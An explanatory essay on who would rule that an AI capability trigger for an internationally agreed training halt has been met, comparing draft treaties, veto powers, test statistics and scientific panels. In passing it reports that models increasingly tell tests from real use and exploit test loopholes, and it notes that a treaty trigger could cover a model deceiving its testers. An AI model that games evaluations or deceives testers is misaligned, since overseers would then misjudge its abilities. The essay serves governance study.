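# Who declares that an AI capability trigger has been reached

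## The decision and its parts

A capability-triggered halt is an arrangement, so far only proposed, in which states agree in advance to stop training the most advanced AI models once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. The ability might be guiding an untrained person through making a pathogen, or carrying out AI research without human help. This condition is called the capability trigger. Somebody must then state officially whether a model has met it. That statement is the trigger finding, and whoever has the authority to make it is the deciding body. The instruction to stop training, called the halt order, follows from the finding and may come from somebody else.

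Other plans limit computing power rather than capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a regime in which states prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, move AI chips into monitored data centres and verify one another's compliance. Inspectors can measure computation during a run, but it is only a proxy for danger. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year, so states would have to keep lowering the limit. A capability trigger addresses the danger itself, but capability is much harder to measure.

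Before anyone can apply a trigger such as "can carry out AI research without human help", somebody has to choose the research problems, set the time and tools the model gets, decide whether a hint from a supervising engineer invalidates a run, and decide how many successes count as "can". The same model may fail with one set of tools and succeed a month later with a better set, without any further training. Competent people will disagree about each of these choices, and some of them work for companies or governments that stand to lose a lead over a rival if the trigger is declared reached. Careful drafting narrows the disagreement but cannot end it, so the agreement has to name somebody to make the decision.

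A test can reveal an ability only in a model that already exists, even if that model is only half-trained. Barnett thinks deleting the model would not solve the problem, because other states could not verify that every copy was gone. The weights of the leading open models (the numbers that make up a trained model) take up about one terabyte, and a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can then run on just a few. If Barnett is right, a trigger set at the feared ability itself comes too late, so the drafters must set it lower, at some earlier warning sign. A lower trigger will also halt more models that would have done no harm.

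### Seven tasks

The question "who decides?" runs together seven tasks, which one body may hold or several may divide between them:

1. Writing the trigger: choosing the ability, the test and the pass mark, and revising them as methods change.
2. Testing the model, which requires access to it, often before release.
3. Making the finding: judging whether the results meet the trigger.
4. Ordering the halt: telling developers what to stop, where and how soon.
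5. Enforcing the order through inspections, chip monitoring or penalties.
6. Hearing appeals from a developer or a state that disputes the finding.
7. Lifting the halt.

In an easy case, testing a model and finding that it has reached the trigger are one task. In a hard case, the tester can report only how many problems the model solved and under what conditions, and somebody else may have to judge whether the conditions were fair. Making that finding differs more sharply from ordering a halt. Whether a model can do something is a technical matter, while the scope of a halt involves money, military risk and how states outside the agreement are likely to act. A panel of scientists could be well placed to make the finding but have no standing to decide the scope of a halt.

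Companies that set their own limits are responsible for most of the seven tasks at once. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, says nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but there is no common benchmark, so each company decides for itself. The weakness of this arrangement is that a company can loosen its own limits, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done. In 2023 it promised to halt work that might be dangerous. Earlier in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*, it loosened the promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

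However the other tasks are allocated, what they can achieve is limited by enforcement. Miailhe puts the United States' share of global AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%. If the United States ignored a halt order, the order would reach at most a quarter of that capacity. The United States and China are currently the main frontier states, meaning states that host the developers of the most capable models. Each would keep a practical say over a halt even if an agreement gave it no formal one. Barnett writes that where states distrust chip monitoring, they might have to switch off their AI chips altogether and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. That would also end the income from running existing models, which would remove much of the willingness to comply.

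### Four standards and two kinds of error

Candidates for the deciding body can be compared on four standards, two of which are speed and expertise. Speed is the time from the first worrying result to a finding that counts, including the time needed to get access to the model and test it. Expertise is the ability to judge such tests, and above all to tell whether a model failed a task because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to draw it out.

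Legitimacy is the willingness of those affected to accept the deciding body's authority when a finding goes against them. Those affected include the developers and frontier states that must obey, and the populations that bear the risk but have no developers of their own. These groups may well want different things from the body.

Veto exposure is how easily one participant can block or undo a finding. A state can do this with a formal right to vote no, but also by withholding the model, delaying an appointment or cutting a budget. How much this matters depends on the default, which is what happens to training if the deciding body reaches no decision. A state can protect its own developer just by stalling if training continues by default, or hold back a rival the same way if training stops by default.

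A deciding body can wrongly find that a model has reached the trigger (a false alarm) or fail to recognise that one has (a miss). A false alarm idles data centres, delays useful products and makes the next finding harder to believe. It also rewards cheating, because a party that carries on while others pause could take the lead, as Anthropic warned in a post reported by the Los Angeles Times. After a miss, training continues, and if Barnett is right that deletion cannot be verified, no later finding fully repairs the damage.

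Barnett concludes that governments should be conservative because they may be unable to recognise a point of no return when they reach it, which is an argument for tolerating false alarms to avoid misses. The opposing argument dates back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months and critics answered that stopping would hamper innovation and give an advantage to whoever did not stop. Both sides can be right about the harms they describe. Moving the pass mark reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires better tests.

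### A result close to the line

In a hypothetical agreement, a model meets the trigger if it solves at least 50% of 40 sealed tasks (20 or more), which are kept secret so that no developer can train a model on them. Three parties test the same model: its developer, the national AI institute of the developer's home state (a government body that tests advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute), and the equivalent institute of a rival state.

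| Tester | Tasks solved, of 40 | Success rate | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 18 | 45% | 5 points below |
| Home state's institute | 19 | 47.5% | 2.5 points below |
| Rival state's institute | 23 | 57.5% | 7.5 points above |

Forty tasks are a small sample of what the model might face, so luck affects the score. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a true rate *p* and *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a true rate of 50% and 40 tasks, that is about 8 percentage points. All three results are within one standard error of the line.

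The chances of error are correspondingly large. A model whose true success rate is exactly 50% would solve fewer than 20 tasks, and so be missed, in about 44% of such tests. A model with a true rate of 55% would still be missed about 21% of the time. A model with a true rate of 45%, which is below the threshold, would reach 20 by luck about 32% of the time. Adding tasks helps slowly, because halving the standard error takes four times as many. It would take 160 tasks to bring it down to about 4 points and 625 to bring it down to 2. Sealed tasks are expensive to write, and each new tester who sees them could leak them.

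The scores also match the testers' interests. The developer and its home state, which would rather avoid a halt, report the lower scores, while the rival reports the high one. But two honest, independent tests of a model at the threshold would differ by five tasks or more about three times in ten, so nobody can tell from the scores alone whether a tester has adjusted a result in its own favor.

There is also no obvious way to combine the three counts. Their average is exactly 20, which meets the trigger, but the middle count is 19, which does not. There is good reason to take the highest, because the trigger concerns what the model can do, and a tester who gets 23 successes may simply have used better tools or more patience than the other two. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If three parties independently test a model whose true success rate is 45%, the chance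 that at least one of them reports 20 or more successes is about 68%. To choose between these readings, a deciding body would have to look at how each party ran its test, and it would need the authority to make its choice binding.

### The position in late 2026

No international body had that authority in late 2026. Agreements that would create one existed only as published drafts.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a system in which governments and developers would decide together when to slow or temporarily pause AI work. Jack Clark, a co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's Anthropic Institute, set out the idea in a post. They compared it to the international regulation of nuclear weapons but conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The Los Angeles Times reported that any pause would need checks against secret work, probably by peer laboratories.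 The company promised talks with policymakers and other developers in the following months. As reported, the proposal specified only that the decision should be collective, with no further detail on who would make it.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. In November he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he acknowledged that it has bad elements and needs watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that month, he also said that both leaders want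 regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. It is unclear what regulations he meant. His statement opposing regulation is much more specific, and an international halt order is close to the clearest example of what it rules out.

The two governments nevertheless agreed in September to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue was to meet by November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, lead it. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times'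 *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help any future deciding body, but they fall well short of an agreement on what should follow from a test.

Even the incident channel had no written trigger, and the United States and China had not yet begun the first of the seven tasks. As of 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wrote in its preview of the November talks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that the two sides first had to settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control.

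Miailhe would consider that a reasonable place to start. He points to the Vienna Convention of 1985, which supplied only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The binding Montreal Protocol followed two years later, after researchers had published the discovery of the ozone hole. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution is less hopeful about AI, calling an arms control treaty for it "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

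Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains that understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

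The dialogue's November session was a separate event. Both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News group. It is uncertain whether the delegations met that day, since no press account of the session or any result from it has been found.

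## Who decides in the published draft agreements

Researchers and campaign groups have published several draft agreements that would stop or limit the training of advanced AI. Most are compute caps like the one Barnett describes. A cap doesn't require anyone to judge a model's abilities, so drafters could treat deciding whether a capability trigger has been reached as a side issue. Several drafts still contain a capability trigger, usually in a single clause, and most of these give no rule for overruling whoever applies it.

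Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that the main trigger for a pause should be a compute limit rather than tests for dangerous capabilities, because such tests miss dangers nobody has thought of. They suggest that an expert panel should regularly revise the limit, using broad capability tests as a guide. The panel would change the limit if a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. Panel members could still disagree about whether a model had reached that level, so disputes over test results would affect where the limit is set.

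### The capability clause in the MIRI draft

The most detailed draft, which Barnett co-wrote, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A run of 10²² operations takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, three times the cap.

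According to the paper proposing the draft agreement, limiting training by capability would be preferable, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. The draft's capability trigger therefore only supplements the cap on training. Under Article IV(2)(e), if monitoring of a run in the monitored band "indicates worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's specialist staff, can order a pause until it considers the run safe to continue.

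The technical body has four of the seven tasks. It tests the model, decides whether the trigger has been reached, orders the halt and lifts it. For testing, it can demand checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Because one body has all these powers, it could act within hours of a bad result, without waiting for one institution to report to another.

The wording is broad. It sets no test or pass mark for "worrisome", and because the technical body "can" order a pause, it may also let a run continue after a worrying result. "Behaviors" extends the trigger beyond abilities, so a model that deceived its testers might qualify without having any dangerous skill. The order may also cover a whole "class of training runs", so a result from one developer's model could stop competitors that use the same method. This breadth helps the technical body respond to unexpected results,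 but it leaves a developer with no standard to cite when it thinks a finding is a false alarm. Articles III and IV do not specify who inside the technical body makes the finding. Only states can start the dispute procedure, so a developer would have to persuade its own government to complain.

The draft does not require a capability finding for runs that break its limits. Article II(2)(a) presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits in Article IV without the technical body's authorisation is trying to create superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would only have to show how large the run was and that the technical body had not authorised it.

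### What one state can block

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, supervises the technical body. The Council's members set policy, adopt and fund the budget, and appoint the Director-General, who heads the technical body for a four-year term that they can renew once. They can invite other states to join their discussions, but only members take part in decisions.

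Under Article III, the Council's own "proactive" decisions need consensus, and any member can veto a decision by the technical body. Both states would therefore have to agree to recall a Director-General, but either one could cancel a decision by the Director-General's staff.

Before a monitored run can start, the state hosting it must report it to the technical body, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. The technical body can refuse the run if it does not get enough access to the data. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the facility, must then both approve the run in writing. They must check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list, but either may also withhold approval or demand changes. The clause does not limit their reasons for doing so.

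Either the United States or China can stop any monitored run from starting, including one in a third country. An American inspector who feared what a Chinese model might become could block its run without any evidence about its abilities. China could hold up a harmless American project to get approval for one of its own. The technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology, but either state can veto the exemption too.

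If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can use emergency powers to immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that must be monitored, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, which requires both states to agree. Pause orders, however, need no confirmation and have no expiry date.

| Decision | Who takes it | What one Council member can do alone | Result if the Council does nothing |
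|---|---|---|---|
| Start a monitored run | Inspectors from both states | Prevent the run | Depends on the inspectors, not the Council |
| Pause a run over its capabilities | Technical body | Cancel the pause, on the text's wording | The pause continues |
| Change a threshold in an emergency | Director-General | Block any extension past 30 days | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Inspect a suspected site at short notice | Executive Council | Block the inspection | No inspection |

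### Whether one state can cancel a pause

Article III(3)(c) gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, which include pause orders. A lawyer could argue for a narrower reading, because the draft's preceding paragraph lists a Council veto only over the body's "recommendations", and an order is not a recommendation. The commentary supports the broader reading, saying that the technical body can decide rapidly, "though these decisions must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide to the draft, also describes a veto over decisions.

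Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, and both states' inspectors have approved the run. Halfway through, the technical body tests a checkpoint, concludes that the model can carry out AI research without human help, and orders a pause. China vetoes the order, and training resumes. Article III does not require China to give reasons and sets no deadline for a veto. It also has no recusal rule, so China can decide a case about its own developer.

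The United States would at least know what had happened. Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments, and each also runs its own verification with its intelligence services. The United States could request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, but the Council must approve it by consensus, so China would have to agree. An inspection would also be of limited use, since both governments already have the test results and the dispute is over what they mean.

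Under the complaints procedure in Article XI, China would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain its actions within five days. If that did not settle the matter, the complaint would go to the Executive Council, where China has one of the two seats. Even an impartial council might find no violation, because no pause order would be in force after China's veto. The United States could argue instead that the run breaks Article I, which forbids activities that materially advance toward superintelligence, but the Council would have to accept that argument too.

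Article XII allows a state to act alone against development aimed at superintelligence, with force as a last resort. In the commentary, the authors hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade states to wait for a ruling first. A state has less reason to wait if the state it complains about can block the ruling.

None of these three articles restores the pause, but two other parts of the draft might help. Article XIII lets the Director-General release detailed test information to other states or the public if that may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A Council member could veto the release only before publication. A Director-General who published first could lose the post only if both states agreed.

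The Director-General could also use the emergency powers to lower the cap to 10²³ operations, which would put the Chinese run above it. Article III provides that emergency changes "remain in effect for thirty days" and mentions the members' vetoes only for the period after that. If this specific rule overrides the general veto, an emergency change to the cap is harder to cancel than a pause order; otherwise, China could veto the new cap too. The draft does not specify whether the rule overrides the veto, or whether a lower cap would apply to a run that the inspectors had already approved.

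The authors gave the two states so much power because, they write, the decision rules reflect "underlying geopolitical realities" and no agreement is viable without both countries. They also wanted few parties to be needed to change the rules, so that the agreement could keep up with the technology. The compute cap limits the damage from a vetoed pause, because the monitored runs are smaller than those behind many leading models of 2025. Runs at the bottom of the monitored band have so far produced models that the authors consider innocuous.

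That protection would disappear in an agreement that copied these rules but had no cap and let frontier training continue until a model reached a capability trigger. The pause would then be the main restraint, and either frontier state could cancel a pause on its own developers. Requiring both states to agree before a pause ends early would prevent this. The draft already requires both to agree to amendments, which the authors say protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax its limits.

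A closely related draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no single member a veto. Under its Article III, a council of 15 supervises the technical staff. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and a conference of all the treaty's parties elects the other ten by region. The council first seeks consensus. If it reaches none within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes can be enough. Challenge inspections also need only a majority, so a suspected state cannot block one alone.

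This version is much less exposed to vetoes, but a frontier state could lose a vote on its own developers and may refuse to join on those terms. By Miailhe's estimate of computing capacity, a council that outvoted the United States would still need American cooperation for most of the halt. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* offers its text as an illustration and states that its drafters are not well versed in international law.

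### National institutes as judges

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty gives capability findings a larger role. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose it in *International Agreements on AI Safety* after reviewing earlier proposals. Training runs above a compute threshold could still go ahead, but the models would have to be tested. National AI institutes would set and revise the threshold, and they or other public bodies would test each model during development, with at least partial access to its inner workings. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and its parties would have to include the United States and China.

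In the paper's abstract, an international network of institutes has "authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". In the detailed recommendations, however, the institutes determine whether the risk is unacceptable, and the states "should ensure" that development pauses and have "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing the pause.

In the abstract, the institutes both make the finding and order the halt. The recommendations can mean the same thing, if states must carry out whatever the institutes decide. But they can also mean that each government receives the finding and then issues its own order, so a government could accept the finding in principle and still delay. The treaty would need a deadline for the order and a consequence for missing it, and the recommendations contain neither.

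They also leave the burden of proof unclear. One sentence requires that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. The next calls for a pause if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on those who want to stop. If an institute is not convinced that the model is safe but cannot show that it is dangerous, the developer has failed to make its case under the first sentence, but nobody has established a reason to pause under the second.

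That case would probably be common. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They propose letting institutes also ask for a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer sets out the hazards and the evidence that it has controlled them. A safety case gives an institute more to judge than a test score does, but it does not specify what happens if the institute is still unsure.

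The largest gap is that there is no rule for when institutes disagree. The 40-task test described earlier, in which a model meets the trigger if it solves at least 20 tasks, illustrates how much this matters. Suppose three institutes test the same model independently, and its true success rate is either 45%, just below the trigger, or 55%, just above it.

| Rule for a finding that the model meets the trigger | False alarm, true rate 45% | Miss, true rate 55% |
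|---|---|---|
| One institute is enough | 68% | 1% |
| Two of three must agree | 24% | 12% |
| All three must agree | 3% | 51% |

Every row has the same tests and the same model. If a treaty does not specify which rule applies, how cautious it is remains undecided, and the states would have to settle that during their first dispute, when each already knows which rule favours its own developer.

In practice, the institute in the country where a model was developed might decide by default. Scholefield and colleagues cite Ziosi and others, who point out that an institute may be able to run tests that need deep access and security clearance only on models developed in its own jurisdiction. Other institutes would then have to accept its results. This would reduce open disagreement, but the American and Chinese institutes, for example, could not check each other's findings, which they have most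 reason to doubt.

China had no official national institute to fill its seat in the network when Scholefield and colleagues wrote in early 2025. Five Chinese organisations, including the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, did similar work between them. The treaty would have to specify which of them could make a finding for China, or whether they would act together.

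The recommendations also lack a procedure for ending a pause. The institutes seem the natural choice to decide when a pause should end, since a developer could fix the fault and ask them for another test. But if a government ordered the pause, it might claim the right to withdraw that order.

### Compute treaties with a capability ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) includes a capability trigger but no body to apply it. Article II(4) requires states to prohibit human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" systems, regardless of how much computation went into them. The treaty also sets two separate compute limits. Regulation applies above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ operations, and states must prohibit development, possession and use above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴.

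The treaty defines human-level AI as AI that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". It does not specify how many tasks, which people set the standard, or who decides whether a model qualifies. Each state would have to decide about the models within its own borders. Each state must also report suspected development of highly dangerous systems to the UN Security Council, but the treaty does not call for the Council to make a finding.

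Under Article XII, two states that disagreed about a model would have to use negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. Neither could force the other to accept an outside judgment. A state could therefore stay within the compute cap, use better algorithms to produce a very capable model, and claim that the model fell short of human level.

Under Article VI of the treaty, states undertake to negotiate in good faith over the creation of an international agency that would adjust both thresholds. The agency could lift the moratorium if there were "compelling evidence" that developers can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Until the agency exists, the states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. The treaty gives no voting rule for the agency or for these meetings. *Taking control* (2023), a companion policy paper by Miotti and Akash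 Wasil, proposes the same annual meeting and assigns enforcement of the cap to a multinational AI organisation called MAGIC.

### Licences instead of findings

PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes a licence system. All UN member states would sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. A developer would need the agency's approval for any training run above a certain size, and again before releasing a model. The group gives an example size of one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

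General models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, face stricter rules and may go ahead only if their safety "can be guaranteed". A model falls under this rule if it has more than 10¹² parameters, uses more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or has "capabilities that are expected to exceed GPT-4". The last condition is a capability trigger that somebody must apply before training, based on a forecast. Scher and colleagues consider it impossible to make such forecasts with confidence, although a cautious agency could treat a doubtful forecast as a reason to refuse.

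Under a licensing system, training cannot begin until the agency approves it, so a state could hold back a rival's developer by keeping the agency deadlocked. The proposal contains no voting rule for the agency and no appeal against a refusal. It also acknowledges that nobody may ever find a way to make such systems safe, in which case the prohibition would be permanent.

### Joint laboratories, a fixed term and developers' pauses

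Four other plans take different approaches, and Scholefield and colleagues' review describes the main institutions and thresholds in three of them. Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation would create an international commission and a joint laboratory. Only the laboratory could develop models using more than 10²³ training operations, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. Both are compute limits, so a halt at the upper one requires measuring the training run but not judging the model.

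The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), uses levels of risk instead. A joint international laboratory would develop models above a "tolerable" level, and the convention would prohibit those above an "unacceptable" level until adequate safety and control mechanisms became available. Neither level is numerical, so somebody must decide when a risk is no longer tolerable. Somebody must also decide later when the new safety mechanisms are adequate. This plan therefore depends on a deciding body more than Bilge's does.

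A framework convention sets out aims and principles and leaves much of the detail to later agreements, called protocols. One aim of this convention is a legitimate process for decisions about the future of humanity. Stating this as an aim recognises the problem but allows states to sign before they have agreed on a solution. The proposal lists nine possible protocols, including one on global public safety and security risks. Rules for determining that a trigger has been reached would fit most naturally there.

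*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Miotti, Bilge and two co-authors, begins with a moratorium on the most powerful models. According to *Local detours on a narrow path*, a commentary on the plan, the moratorium would last 20 years to allow time for research on safe systems. It would start without any finding that a particular model had become dangerous. Because the term is fixed, states also would not have to vote on whether the danger had passed, but the end date may prove too early or too late.

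Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) comes closest to a capability-triggered halt, although it is a scheme for AI developers, not a treaty between states. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, tests for dangerous capabilities determine whether a developer may continue to develop or release a model. This leaves fewer steps between a test result and a pause, but it gives whoever chooses and runs the tests great influence over the decision. Scholefield and colleagues warn that developers have a conflict of interest when they test their own products.

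### The decision clauses compared

In the table, "no rule" means that the proposal's decision provisions do not address the point, and "not in review" means that Scholefield and colleagues' account does not cover it.

| Draft | Deciding body | Decision rule | Legal force | Who can lift a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Technical body, for monitored runs | Its own judgment that capabilities or behaviours are "worrisome"; no internal voting rule | Order under a treaty, open to veto by the United States or China | Technical body; on the text's wording, also either state by veto |
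| Book-website draft, Article III | Council of 15, which supervises the technical staff | Consensus; after 24 hours, a majority | Treaty | No rule in Article III |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National AI institutes | Unacceptable risk; no rule for disagreement | Treaty; states carry out the pause | No rule |
| Miotti's compute-cap treaty | Each state, by implication, for human-level AI | No rule | Treaty duty to prohibit | A future agency can lift the compute moratorium; no rule for the capability ban |
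| PauseAI's proposal | International agency | Approval before training; no voting rule | Treaty; no large run without approval | The agency, by approving a run whose safety "can be guaranteed" |
| Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation | None needed for a capability finding; fixed compute limits apply | Computation used in training | Treaty | Not in review |
| *A Narrow Path* | None needed to start the moratorium | 20-year term | Treaty | Set by the term |
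| Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges | Not in review | "Tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk; voting rule not in review | Framework convention with protocols | Condition set (adequate safety and control mechanisms); body not in review |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Not in review | Results of dangerous-capability tests | Coordination scheme for developers | Not in review |

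## A scientific panel as the deciding body

Al Ramiah and colleagues would let an expert panel revise a compute limit. A bolder design would let independent scientists decide whether the trigger has been reached. This ruling panel's conclusion would be the official finding, and a halt order would follow without anyone else reconsidering the evidence. An assessment panel only reports what researchers know, and governments may act on its report or ignore it. Some bodies fall in between, such as the European Union's scientific panel, which can alert a regulator to a dangerous model. No ruling panel for AI exists, but there are two international assessment panels, and their rules show how much would have to change to create one.

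### The two existing panels

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add briefs on particular themes. They work from existing research, and their remit excludes military AI.

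More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the panel, according to the United Nations. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, from all five UN regions, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

The UN's scientific panel on AI published its first report on 1 July, according to UN News (2026). Its members wrote the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report covers subjects from farming to child safety, and one of its main conclusions is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure them. The members declare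 "broad" agreement with the findings, but none has to endorse every point.

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. It originated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, after which the British government commissioned Bengio to chair it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 30 people write the report, and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations comments on drafts. The 2026 edition lists China among those countries, but not the United States. Industry reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also comment. The writers issue shorter updates between editions, including one in November 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025).

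The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for the first edition. The chair seeks consensus in the advisory panel and decides alone if the panel can't reach it. Members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The report makes no policy recommendations.

### What would have to change

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | Ruling panel |
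|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Existing research | Existing research | Tests of one model, often before release |
| Timing | One report a year, plus briefs | Two full editions in 13 months, plus updates | A deadline of days or weeks |
| Decision rule | None in the founding resolution | Chair has the final say | A voting rule and a default |
| Secrecy | Public reports | Open process, subject to government classification | Sealed tasks and trade secrets stay closed |

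Access to unreleased models would probably be the hardest of these to obtain. Government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share, according to the United Nations report. In the 40-task example, a panel in that position might see only the developer's 18 successes, not the rival institute's 23. An agreement would have to give the panel the right to demand a copy of the model, and either its own testing staff or the power to instruct other testers. Some methods of checking whether a model is hiding an ability also need access to its inner workings.

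The panel would also need a deadline. The same report cites an estimate that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, task length would grow by about 35% to 70% in the three months the members took to write the report. Ruling on one model is a much smaller job than surveying the whole field, so a few members who are always on call could decide far more quickly.

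A panel that decides whether a trigger has been reached would have to keep its test tasks secret. It could publish its vote, the scores and the testing conditions, but outsiders would be unable to check the tasks. The UN panel is restricted to civilian AI. A deciding panel would have to cover military AI too, or a state could avoid a ruling on a model by transferring it to a military programme.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single process could satisfy all of these requirements, because including more countries wins political support but slows the process, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the companies' newest data. They recommended two reports, a slower one with deep government involvement and a faster one led by scientists. A panel that decides whether a trigger has been reached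 could not divide its work that way, because each finding would have to be both quick and acceptable to the states it binds.

### The argument from expertise

The case for a ruling panel can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether a model has reached a capability trigger is a technical question.
2. Experts answer technical questions more reliably than diplomats or politicians do.
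3. The decision should go to whoever is most likely to get the answer right.
4. Experts should therefore decide.

Premise 2 has good support. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. Even experts can misread a low score from such a model, and a diplomat would have little basis for interpreting it.

Premise 1 is weaker because it combines two questions. Whether a model can do X is largely a technical question, but whether that is enough to halt also depends on how much risk is acceptable. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. Someone more cautious could have taken the same results as a reason to stop. Better tests might have reduced the uncertainty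 but could not have determined how much of it to accept.

A simple calculation separates the two judgments. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the ability, *F* the harm from a false alarm and *M* the harm from a miss. The expected harm, meaning the harm multiplied by its probability, is (1 − *p*)*F* if training halts and *pM* if it continues. Halting is the less harmful choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

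A 10% probability that the trigger has been reached is enough to justify a halt if a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, but the threshold rises to 50% if the two are equally harmful. Specialists in AI testing can estimate that probability, but they have no special authority to judge how harmful each error would be, which involves delayed medicines, military risk and possible deaths.

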